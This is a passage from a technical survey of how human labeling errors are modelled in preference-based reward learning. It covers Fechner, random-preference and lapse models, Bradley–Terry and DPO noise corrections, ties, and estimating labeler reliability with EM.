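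The first-place counts probably overstate how well the constant-error model fits. Participants could choose either gamble or say they were indifferent, and the constant-error formula counts "indifferent" and the wrong gamble together as a mistake. The Fechner model has to predict which of the three answers a person gives, which is harder, so its likelihood is lower even if it describes the person equally well. However, the search for the best constant-error fit was not guaranteed to find it, which could have lowered that model's first-place count.

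Carbone and Hey also discuss why people might make errors at a constant rate even though some questions are harder than others. In a theory from 1980, people keep comparing two options until the chance of a mistake falls to a level they accept, so they think longer when the options are close in value and end up equally accurate on every question. Carbone and Hey object that a person would need to know the difference in value to work out how many comparisons to make, and would then already know which option is better.

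A person could avoid this problem by stopping as soon as one option is ahead by k comparisons. This rule doesn't require knowing the gap, but it makes the error rate depend on the gap again. If each comparison favours the better option with probability q, the odds of a correct final answer are (q/(1 − q))ᵏ. If the odds from a single comparison grow exponentially with the gap, this is the Boltzmann model, with β proportional to k. Thinking longer, by using a larger k, would make the person more accurate, but they would still make the most errors when the gap is small.

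### Error rates that depend on the question

Loomes and colleagues asked 274 people to choose between two gambles in each of nine pairs, six times per pair. If everyone made errors at the same constant rate e, the chance that a person's six answers all agree would be (1 − e)⁶ + e⁶ for every pair. The table shows the results for three of the pairs and the error rate each implies.

| Choice | Same answer all six times | Implied error rate |
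|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of €22, or 80% chance of €20 and otherwise €8 | 89% | 2% |
| 25% chance of €84, or 25% chance of €60 and otherwise €8 | 56% | 9% |
| 40% chance of €36 and otherwise €9, or 80% chance of €20 and otherwise €8 | 33% | 17% |

No single error rate fits all three. This is stronger evidence against a constant rate than Carbone and Hey's comparison, because it does not depend on a theory of what people prefer.

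Loomes and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which five of the 45 pairs of gambles had a clearly correct answer because one gamble dominated the other. The dominant gamble usually offered a 5-point higher chance of the best payoff and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. The 92 participants answered every question twice. On the 40 ordinary pairs, they changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%, which implies an error rate of about 10% per answer. At that rate, they would have chosen the dominated gamble in about 94 of 920 answers, but they chose it in only 13.

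### Too many dominated choices

These 13 mistakes are also a problem for the Fechner model, because the expected values in the dominance pairs were mostly closer together than in the ordinary pairs. If the gap in value determined the error rate, people should have made at least as many mistakes on the dominance pairs as on the ordinary ones.

Loomes and colleagues give an example of two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. One pays €20 or nothing, and the other pays €20 or 5 cents. The expected values differ by 2.5 cents, so if value is measured in euros, the Boltzmann model at β = 1 predicts that people choose the worse gamble 49.4% of the time. A person who noticed the extra 5 cents would almost never choose it.

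The model fails here because it adds separate noise to the value of each gamble, as it did with the two nearly identical Pac-Man clips. An agent that learns from such comparisons could overestimate small differences. At β = 1, thirteen mistakes in 920 answers correspond to a value gap of 4.2, while an error rate of 10% corresponds to a gap of only 2.2. The agent would infer that the gambles in the dominance pairs differed more in value than those in the ordinary pairs, when they were only easier to compare.

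The Fechner model also fails when neither gamble dominates, so it isn't enough to assume that people reject dominated options before weighing values. In the first pair in the table above, both gambles have an expected value of €17.60. Loomes and colleagues also asked people, six times per gamble, what sure sum would be worth as much as the gamble. When they compared each person's answers for the two gambles, the 80% chance of €22 had the higher value in 41% of comparisons. If choices came from the same noisy values, people should have chosen that gamble about as often, but they chose it 3% of the time.

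### Preferences that change from one choice to the next

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a third account in 1963, the random-preference model. In this model, choices vary because people's values vary, not because people make errors around one fixed set of values. For example, a person may feel more cautious on one occasion than on another. On each occasion, the person applies one set of values to both options and chooses the better one. The probability of choosing an option is therefore the probability that the person's values on that occasion favor it.

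This explains the results that contradict the Fechner model. Everyone who prefers more money to less should choose the gamble with the extra 5 cents, however cautious they feel. The two gambles worth €17.60 on average differ only in risk, so anyone who is at all cautious prefers the safer one. The sure sum a person would accept for either gamble still varies with their mood, which is why the stated values overlap so much.

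Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested the Fechner assumption that the noise in one gamble's value does not depend on the alternative. The noisier a gamble's value, the more slowly the share of people who choose it falls as the alternative improves. They offered 138 students a risky gamble, a 25% chance of £40, and a safer one, which was a 90% chance of £10 for half the students and a 65% chance of £10 for the rest. They compared each gamble with sure sums from £4 to £10 and with chances of £60 ranging from 10% to 25%.

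The riskier gamble's value seemed noisier than the safer one's when students compared the gambles with sure sums, but less noisy when they compared them with chances of winning £60. About 73% of the students showed this reversal and 14% showed the opposite one. Each student saw each choice only three times, which is too few to trace a detailed curve for any one student, but the difference between 73% and 14% is far too large to be due to chance.

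A random-preference model produces the same reversal. Suppose a person values a payoff of x pounds at xʳ, where r is below 1 when they are cautious and above 1 when they enjoy risk. For three states of mind, the table shows the sure sum and the chance of winning £60 that the person would value as much as each gamble.

| State of mind | 25% chance of £40, as a sure sum | 65% chance of £10, as a sure sum | 25% chance of £40, as a chance of £60 | 65% chance of £10, as a chance of £60 |
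|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, r = 0.5 | £2.50 | £4.20 | 20% | 27% |
| Neutral, r = 1 | £10.00 | £6.50 | 17% | 11% |
| Risk-seeking, r = 1.5 | £15.90 | £7.50 | 14% | 4% |

The risky gamble's value varies more when the person measures it in sure sums, and the safer gamble's value varies more when they measure it in chances of winning £60. Butler and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a family of twenty such utility functions, and also with a newer Fechner model in which the noise depends on both options. Their data are therefore inconsistent with independent noise but do not prove that preferences vary.

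Random preference alone cannot explain the 13 dominated choices because it predicts none, but a small number of trembles can. Half of all random answers are right, so an error rate of 1.4% corresponds to a lapse rate of about 3%.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, tested random preference, Fechner noise and trembles in various combinations, using the choices of two samples of 46 people who each answered 90 questions. These numbers match the 1998 experiment, which asked 92 participants 45 questions twice, so the 2002 results probably come from the same data and are not independent confirmation. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with trembles and rank-dependent utility. As participants gained experience, they trembled less often and their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. A tremble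 rate estimated from a person's early answers may therefore be too high for later ones.

These models do not explain every inconsistency. Loomes and colleagues asked people what sure sum, and what chance of winning €120, would be worth as much as each gamble. One gamble offered a 25% chance of €84 and another a 55% chance of €36. Of the 274 people, 148 gave the €84 gamble the higher sure sum but the €36 gamble the higher chance of €120. Nobody did the reverse. These figures use the median of each person's six answers, so occasional slips cannot explain them. A trainer whose ranking depends on how the question is asked has a systematic bias that changing C or β would not correct.

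### How the choice rule affects comparisons of theories

Zilker (2022), in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, used simulations to show how much the error model, or choice rule, can matter, although researchers often treat it as a technical detail. She compared expected utility theory with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

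One of her examples is the choice between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. With typical parameters, both expected utility and prospect theory favour the $4 gamble, by value gaps of 0.02 and 0.12 respectively. With a constant error rate of 10%, both theories predict that people choose it 90% of the time, so people's answers cannot be used to tell the theories apart. With the logistic rule and a coefficient of 5, expected utility predicts 53% and prospect theory 64%.

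Zilker then simulated choices on 30 sets of 100 questions on which the two theories favour the same gamble but by different amounts. She measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each theory. When she analyzed the choices with a constant error rate, the typical Bayes factor was below 3 to 1, whichever theory had generated them. When she used the logistic rule both to generate and to analyze the choices, the typical Bayes factor favoured the theory that had generated them, by about 25 to 1 for expected utility and hundreds of trillions to one for prospect theory.

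The logistic rule also gave strong evidence for the wrong theory. When Zilker generated choices from expected utility with a constant error rate of 10% and analyzed them with the logistic rule, the typical Bayes factor was about a quadrillion to one in favour of prospect theory. This is probably because a steady 90% preference does not fit the logistic curve, and prospect theory has an extra parameter that can reshape the value gaps to fit it better. Zilker counts such a comparison as informative because she measures how far the data should shift a researcher's beliefs, whether or not the shift is in the right direction. It is therefore safer to follow her advice to check conclusions under several choice rules than to choose the logistic rule for the strength of its evidence.

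An agent that infers rewards from comparisons can misjudge how much better one option is than another. If a trainer picks the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, an agent that assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and looks at each pair separately will estimate every gap at 2.2 points. It would then treat going Up instead of Left, which loses 0.1 points, as just as serious as going Down, which loses 10.

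## Preference labels for language models

When developers fine-tune a language model on human choices, a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score, to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the two-option Boltzmann formula. If d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, each comparison adds a loss of

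$$-\log \sigma(d)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with β absorbed into the scores.

Preference data for reward models are very sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward models with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still learn because it scores responses by their features, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar texts. But there are no repeat labels to correct a mistake, and the loss keeps falling as the score gap d grows, so training keeps widening the gap in the direction of the label even if the label is wrong.

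### A softmax with lapses

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss for clips of simulated robots and Atari games before other researchers applied it to text. They added the lapse rate of 10% mentioned earlier, so the probability that a labeler prefers one option to another is

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\beta d) + 0.05$$

where d is the value gap in the first option's favour. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero even when the gap is extreme. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so occasional slips are plausible. As *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out, they did not explain why they chose 10%. That paper fits the rate to the data instead.

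No answer can have a probability below 0.05, so the penalty for one label is at most −ln 0.05, the limit of about 3 units given earlier.

When the model includes lapses, a contradictory label's influence on training also fades as the learned gap grows. Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. If a label contradicts a learned gap of 4, the slope is 0.98 without lapses and 0.24 with them. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 1 without lapses and less than 0.001 with them, so training with lapses almost ignores the label. This helps if the learned scores are right, but if early mistakes have put Down 10 points ahead of Left, correct labels will barely change the scores either.

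An assumed lapse rate that is too high can exaggerate large gaps. Suppose a labeler chooses Left over Down 99% of the time. Without lapses, the best-fitting gap is 4.6. With a lapse rate of 10%, the formula caps the probability of choosing Left at 95%, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows and the best fit is infinite. Christiano and colleagues penalized large network weights, which keeps the scores finite.

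### Constant flip rates

A labeler who answers at random 10% of the time behaves exactly like one who makes a Boltzmann choice and then reverses it 5% of the time, because

$$0.9\,\sigma(\beta d) + 0.05 = 0.95\,\sigma(\beta d) + 0.05\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta d)\big)$$

Work on language models mostly uses Boltzmann rationality. Much of it concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The loss is again −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

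Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each Boltzmann choice is flipped with probability ε, which is below one half and the same for every comparison. They compare two ways of allowing for this. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the label smoothing described earlier:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

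Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the unflipped labels. Both methods need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

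The table compares these losses at ε = 0.05 with the exact likelihood, which Christiano and colleagues used. The last column assumes unlimited labels on one pair with a true gap of 4.

| Loss | Penalty for a label that contradicts a gap of 4 | Same, for a gap of 10 | Gap learned when 5% of labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Exact likelihood with flips | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
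| Label smoothing | 3.8 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Robust DPO | 4.2 | 10.6 | 4.0 |

Label smoothing shrinks the estimated gap even more than plain DPO does. But it keeps the gap from growing without limit, because its loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), here 2.9. This is useful when each pair has only one label, even if every label is correct.

Robust DPO recovers the true gap on average but gives a single contradictory label slightly more weight than plain DPO does. Its loss also has no minimum on a single comparison, because it keeps falling as d grows. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming bounded model parameters. They calculate that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

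The exact likelihood has been rejected because its average over label flips differs from the clean loss. This objection is weak, since the two losses have their minimum at the same reward gap, and only the exact likelihood limits the penalty for a labeling mistake.

### How the corrections perform

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 comparisons at random, then trained a small language model on them to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The final reviews scored 0.99 out of 1 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model instead, label smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94. The test suited the assumption of a constant flip rate, because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

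Both corrections now look weak beside newer methods. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1, so that the probability of the label is

$$w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)$$

A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, one half removes its effect, and 0 reverses the label. Training keeps most weights at exactly 1 and lowers them only for labels that the model's predictions strongly contradict. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates the probability that each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

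Luo and colleagues tested the methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 comparisons. They flipped some labels at random and gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
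|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Correct, flipped or tied | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| A weight for each comparison | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

On average, robust DPO recovered about half of the performance lost to flipped labels, even though the labels were flipped exactly as it assumes. Label smoothing made performance worse. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a better result for smoothing. On safety comparisons with up to 30% of labels flipped, smoothing and robust DPO both slowed the decline in performance, but it was still noticeable.

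A simulation by Luo and colleagues suggests why a constant correction achieves so little. They learned weights on response features from comparisons with some labels flipped at random. Robust DPO reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the angle between the learned and true weights at 0.38. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the gaps between the responses' scores but not the angle or the order of the responses. The correction therefore made the gaps more accurate without improving the ranking. The size of the gaps still matters in DPO, because wider gaps take the model further from the original.

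Part of the two newer methods' success may come from something other than finding mistakes. They also beat plain DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. *PLC-DPO*'s corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet it did as well as the more selective method, which lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. A reward model judged all these comparisons, so people might rank the methods differently.

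No method can find most of the flipped labels in close pairs when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues show that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a test that knows the true values is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the gap between those values. This error rate is 47.5% at a gap of 0.1 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. Finding every flip in a set of n comparisons requires gaps of about ln n or larger, which is about 10 for their 19,852 comparisons.

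### Disagreement about close responses

If two labelers make independent errors at a constant rate of 20%, the probability that they agree is 68% for every pair of responses. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, it is 50% when the responses' rewards differ by 0.1 and 96% when they differ by 4.

Recent evidence favours the second pattern, in which labelers agree more when the answers differ more in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judged long answers from six systems, several of which were similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports agreement barely above 50% on texts by leading models, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same labelers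 voted 7–0 on three pairs with a clear difference in quality. Seven coin tosses all match once in 64 attempts on average, so three unanimous votes are only weak evidence by themselves.

Labelers can disagree often on close pairs without answering at random. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* attributes this disagreement to labelers weighing the same qualities differently. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead found signs of indecision. Labelers who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often (p = 0.002).

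Asking the same person to repeat a comparison can separate these explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past questions. One response in each pair was written with access to personal information about the participant, and the other without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
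|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People changed their answers in about a third of cases, so differences between people cannot explain all the noise. This counts against one derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, set out by Sun and colleagues, which assumes that each labeler has fixed opinions and that only the choice of labeler is random.

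A constant error rate of 20% predicts exactly the overall figure of 68%. Only the split by strength can distinguish the models. It suggests that errors depend on value, but a difference of 15 points in a sample this small could easily be chance. Even the "much better" answers changed in 26% of cases. With a lapse rate of 10%, fewer than 10% of answers would change when the gap in value is very large, so some of these gaps were probably modest, or people's preferences had changed.

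A data set's error rate therefore depends on its pairs as well as on its labelers. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the rate between 20% and 40%. Sun and colleagues calculate that, under the Boltzmann model, labelers get 67.5% of comparisons right if the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/β. If the standard deviation is about three times as large, the same labelers get 84% right. A flip rate estimated on one set of responses may thus be wrong for the same labelers on another set.

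### Ties

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks were ties. If labelers must choose anyway and each pair has only one label, a tie enters the reward model's training data as a clear preference.

Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie and recorded it as half a vote for each option, so the loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. They left out pairs that people said they could not compare.

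The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, treats a tie as a third answer. An option wins only if its perceived value exceeds the other's by at least a margin η:

$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\eta), \qquad P(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\eta)$$

where d is the value of a minus the value of b. A tie takes up the remaining probability. With η = 1, the labeler declares a tie between Left and Up 46% of the time, between Left and Right 4% of the time, and between Left and Down almost never. The tie probability works out as

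$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\eta}-1)\,\sigma(d-\eta)\,\sigma(-d-\eta)$$

For a fixed η, a tie has the same effect on the estimated gap as one win for each option. Recording the tie as half a vote for each gives it less weight.

People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A model with a single margin for everyone would wrongly treat some of these ties as evidence about the options. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, uses one shared margin and adds a reliability coefficient for each annotator. The coefficient accounts for careless annotators, but the model does not directly represent a careful annotator who rarely sees a difference.

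The model in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) can represent that person. It gives each labeler a table of probabilities for answering "worse", "tie" or "better", given each true answer. Someone might recognise 90% of true ties but also call 30% of real differences ties. The table extends the fixed-consistency model to three answers and to individual labelers, but still ignores the size of the gap, so it predicts as many false ties between Left and Down as between Left and Up.

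### Does a reward model need the Bradley–Terry form?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Developers who use it to pick the best of several responses would choose the same one if its scores were any increasing transformation of the true values. Sun and colleagues assume only that a labeler's accuracy rises with the value gap, from 50% towards 100%, along a curve of any shape. The Boltzmann model fits this assumption, as does a model with normally distributed errors. Adding lapses would lower the curve but not reverse the order of the responses.

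Developers can replace the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning then serve as the score. Any standard classification method can be used, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss requires a model that compares two scores.

However, a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent. Suppose labelers compare Up only with Left and Right only with Down. At β = 1, Up wins 47.5% of its comparisons and Right wins 99.8%, so the classifier would rank Right above Up, even though Up is worth 3.9 points more. The scores rank responses correctly only if the opponents are similar on average, as they are when researchers pair responses at random. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as the log-odds of winning random comparisons.

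They also recommend comparing responses to different prompts. Under their assumptions, this widens the average gap between the two responses and so raises the share of correct labels. The result assumes that the labeler's accuracy depends only on this gap, but people may find it harder to compare a good recipe with a good proof than to compare two recipes.

Some uses of a reward model depend on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, a reward gap of 4 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 55. If unmodelled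 label flips had shrunk the gap to 2.6, the order would be the same but the factor would be only about 14.

### Separate noise levels for labelers and questions

Pooling everyone's labels can hide what individuals want. Suppose half of the labelers prefer a short answer to a long one by 4 points, and the other half prefer the long one by 4 points. Their pooled labels split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both answers the same score. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may match no actual person. Its method adjusts the scores separately for each rater and pulls the adjustments towards the group's average.

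The simplest personal noise model gives each labeler their own β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that this is still restrictive because each person's β stays the same in every context. A programmer might judge code reliably and poetry almost at random. Some recent models therefore let β vary with the type of context or the labeler's characteristics. Horter and colleagues argue that β should depend on the specific feedback.

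Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary by prompt, since labelers may find it harder to judge answers to an unclear request. They also use the strength of each preference. Their loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{d - m}{q}\right)$$

where m is a margin that grows with the stated strength and q is the prompt's noise scale. A label of "much better" thus calls for a larger gap than "slightly better", and a large q makes training less sensitive to how far the gap falls short.

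As with β, choices alone cannot separate q from the size of the value gaps. The margins can help, but only when a prompt has at least two comparisons. Most prompts in the data used by Khorasani and colleagues have only one pair of responses, so they predict q from features of the prompt and keep it between 0.5 and 2. They warn that the estimate may also reflect model errors unrelated to labelers. Their best version beat plain DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by a reward model. That version also adjusts for response length, so these figures do not show how much the noise scale contributed.

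*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the probability that a label is flipped depend on the pair being compared. A comparison with a flip probability of one half has no effect on training, and one with a higher probability can count in favor of the response the labeler rejected. Both this method and the weights used by Luo and colleagues use the language model's own preferences to help decide which labels to distrust, so they can treat an unusual but sincere preference as a mistake.

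Reliability scores for whole labelers carry the same risk. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 labelers in the MultiPref data set. It found a group with low reliability even when it started by assuming that labelers were 95% or 99% reliable on average. But a labeler gets a low score by repeatedly contradicting the model's preferences, which both careless people and people with minority tastes do.

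*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting labelers by how consistent their own answers are, for example over time and across different framings of a question. This protects people with stable minority tastes but, as noted earlier, also gives weight to consistent mistakes.

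## Estimating the parameters from data

A designer can measure a trainer's error rate by asking questions whose answers the designer already knows. Without such questions, the agent has to check the trainer against other trainers or against its own experience of reward, both of which can also be wrong.

### When the designer knows the answers

Suppose a trainer labels 100 actions and the designer knows which of them are optimal. If 78 labels are correct, the best estimate of C is 0.78. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.86. Advise gives each label a weight of ln(C/(1 − C)), which is 0.85 at the bottom of this interval and 1.8 at the top. If an action received four more positive labels than negative ones, the odds that it is optimal would be multiplied by between about 30 and 1,400. Halving the width of the interval would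 take about 400 labels in total.

If the 100 answers are comparisons with the same value gap g, and the trainer gets a share p of them right, the estimate of β is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A trainer who is right 78% of the time has a β of 1.27 if the gap is 1 and 0.127 if the gap is 10.

If errors depend on value, an estimate of C from easy states is too high for hard ones. A trainer with β = 1 prefers Left to Right in 98.2% of comparisons, which gives each answer a weight of 4. The same trainer prefers Left to Up in only 52.5% of comparisons, so those answers should have a weight of 0.1. An agent that used C = 0.982 for both pairs would give each answer about Left and Up 40 times the correct weight. An estimate of β can also mislead if the error rate is constant. If a trainer is right 78% of the time at every gap in value, fitting β at a gap of 1 gives 1.27. That β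 predicts one mistake in about 300,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, but the trainer would be wrong in 22% of them.

If the questions vary, the designer can choose the β that makes the full set of answers most likely. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a reward function to pursue and fitted β to their choices in this way. At the best-fitting β, the average reward of the trainer's choices equals the average that the model predicts. A trainer who makes rare but serious mistakes can therefore get the same β as one who makes frequent small mistakes.

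The precision of the estimate also depends on how difficult the questions are. If a trainer with β = 1 compares Left with Right 20 times, there is a 70% chance of no mistakes, in which case the estimate of β is infinite. Comparisons of Left with Up give little information about β because the answers are close to coin tosses. Comparisons are most informative about β when the trainer gets them right about 92% of the time, which at β = 1 means a gap of 2.4. A hundred of these give a standard error of 0.15, compared with 2.0 for a hundred comparisons of Left with Up.

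Calibration also requires the person to adopt the designer's reward function instead of their own preferences, which Ghosal and colleagues admit can be difficult. In their user study, they estimated β for each reward function from the same person's feedback on the other four. This would be impossible in a real task where nobody knows the rewards.

### Agreement between trainers

The researchers in the text-summary project mentioned at the start agreed with each other in about 73% of cases. If two trainers have the same consistency and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

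$$C^2 + (1-C)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives C = 0.84. (The other solution, 0.16, describes two trainers who are usually wrong.)

Shared bias inflates the estimate of C. Suppose both trainers have the same false belief about 10% of cases and also make independent slips 16% of the time. The false belief affects both in the same way, so they still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 77% of the time. If they made no slips, they would always agree, and the formula would give C = 1.

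Agreement between two trainers also can't show which of them is better. A perfect trainer and one with C = 0.73 would agree 73% of the time too. A third trainer makes it possible to tell. If $a_{12}$ is how often trainers 1 and 2 agree, and so on for the other pairs, then

$$(2C_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

For example, if trainers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58%, and 2 and 3 agree 56%, their consistencies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The calculation assumes that the trainers' errors are independent and that each trainer is right more than half the time.

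### Estimating answers and error rates together

A designer who knew the right answers could easily calculate each trainer's error rate, and one who knew the error rates could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene estimate the answers and the error rates together. Erskine and colleagues describe this as one of the earliest attempts to calculate trainers' reliability explicitly.

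Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current estimates of the trainers' error rates to calculate the probability that each possible answer is correct. The maximization step re-estimates each trainer's error rate, counting each label as partly right and partly wrong according to those probabilities. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

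Suppose the three trainers in the example each label the same large set of actions, half of which are optimal. A natural first step is to treat the majority label for each action as correct.

| Estimated consistency | Trainer 1 | Trainer 2 | Trainer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| After one round of EM | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| After many rounds | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

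Comparing trainer 3 with the majority vote overestimates its consistency, because its own vote helps decide the majority. With the final estimates, the agent can sometimes overrule the majority. If trainer 1 says "right" and the other two say "wrong", the odds are 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1, that trainer 1 is correct.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed labels, but EM can converge to a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. It also assumes that trainers' errors are independent, so if most trainers shared a false belief, it would treat that belief as correct and underestimate the reliability of anyone who disagreed.

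### Estimating C while the agent learns

An agent that also collects reward has another source of evidence about which actions are optimal. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, by Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, uses this to estimate C for Advise. For an action with $h^+$ "right" labels and $h^-$ "wrong" labels, the new estimate of C is

$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{P_1\,h^+ + P_0\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

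where $P_1$ is the current probability that the action is optimal and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$. These probabilities combine the labels with the reward policy. The estimate starts at C = 0.5, where labels carry no weight, so the first round depends on the reward policy alone.

Suppose C is the same for every action in a state, and the trainer has labeled only Left there, four times "right" and once "wrong". If the reward policy gives Left a 60% chance of being optimal, the first update sets the estimate of C to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and further updates raise it to about 0.8. If the reward policy gives Left a 30% chance, the first update gives 0.38, and the estimate then falls to about 0.2. The agent then treats the trainer as usually wrong, although the error may be in what the agent has learned about the game.

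Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the estimates over the states and actions the agent visits. Each estimate is weighted in proportion to both the number of labels in the state and the sum of the absolute action values there. These values start at zero and grow as the agent learns, so early estimates, which are the most likely to be wrong, get little weight. The weighting is crude because large values can be inaccurate, and Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the values start near zero.

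They tested the method in the five-by-five Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labeled 20% of the agent's actions. The estimates converged towards the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without trainers or one that assumed C = 0.8 for all eight. The comparison appears only as learning curves averaged over 200 runs, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

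A calculation shows why the gain should be large. Suppose the eight consistencies are 0.2, 0.3, and so on up to 0.9, and each trainer labels an optimal action once. An agent that assumes 0.8 for everyone gets much less evidence from these labels than it expects, because the bad trainers nearly cancel the good ones. The average net count is only 0.8, which corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in the action's favour, and the count is often negative by chance. With the correct weights, labels from the trainers below 0.5 count in reverse, and the average evidence corresponds to odds of about 71 to 1.

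With one trainer at a time, the agent learned about equally well from C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 when it could estimate C. When it instead assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer, it performed severely worse with a trainer whose consistency was very different.

### Priors and the choice of questions

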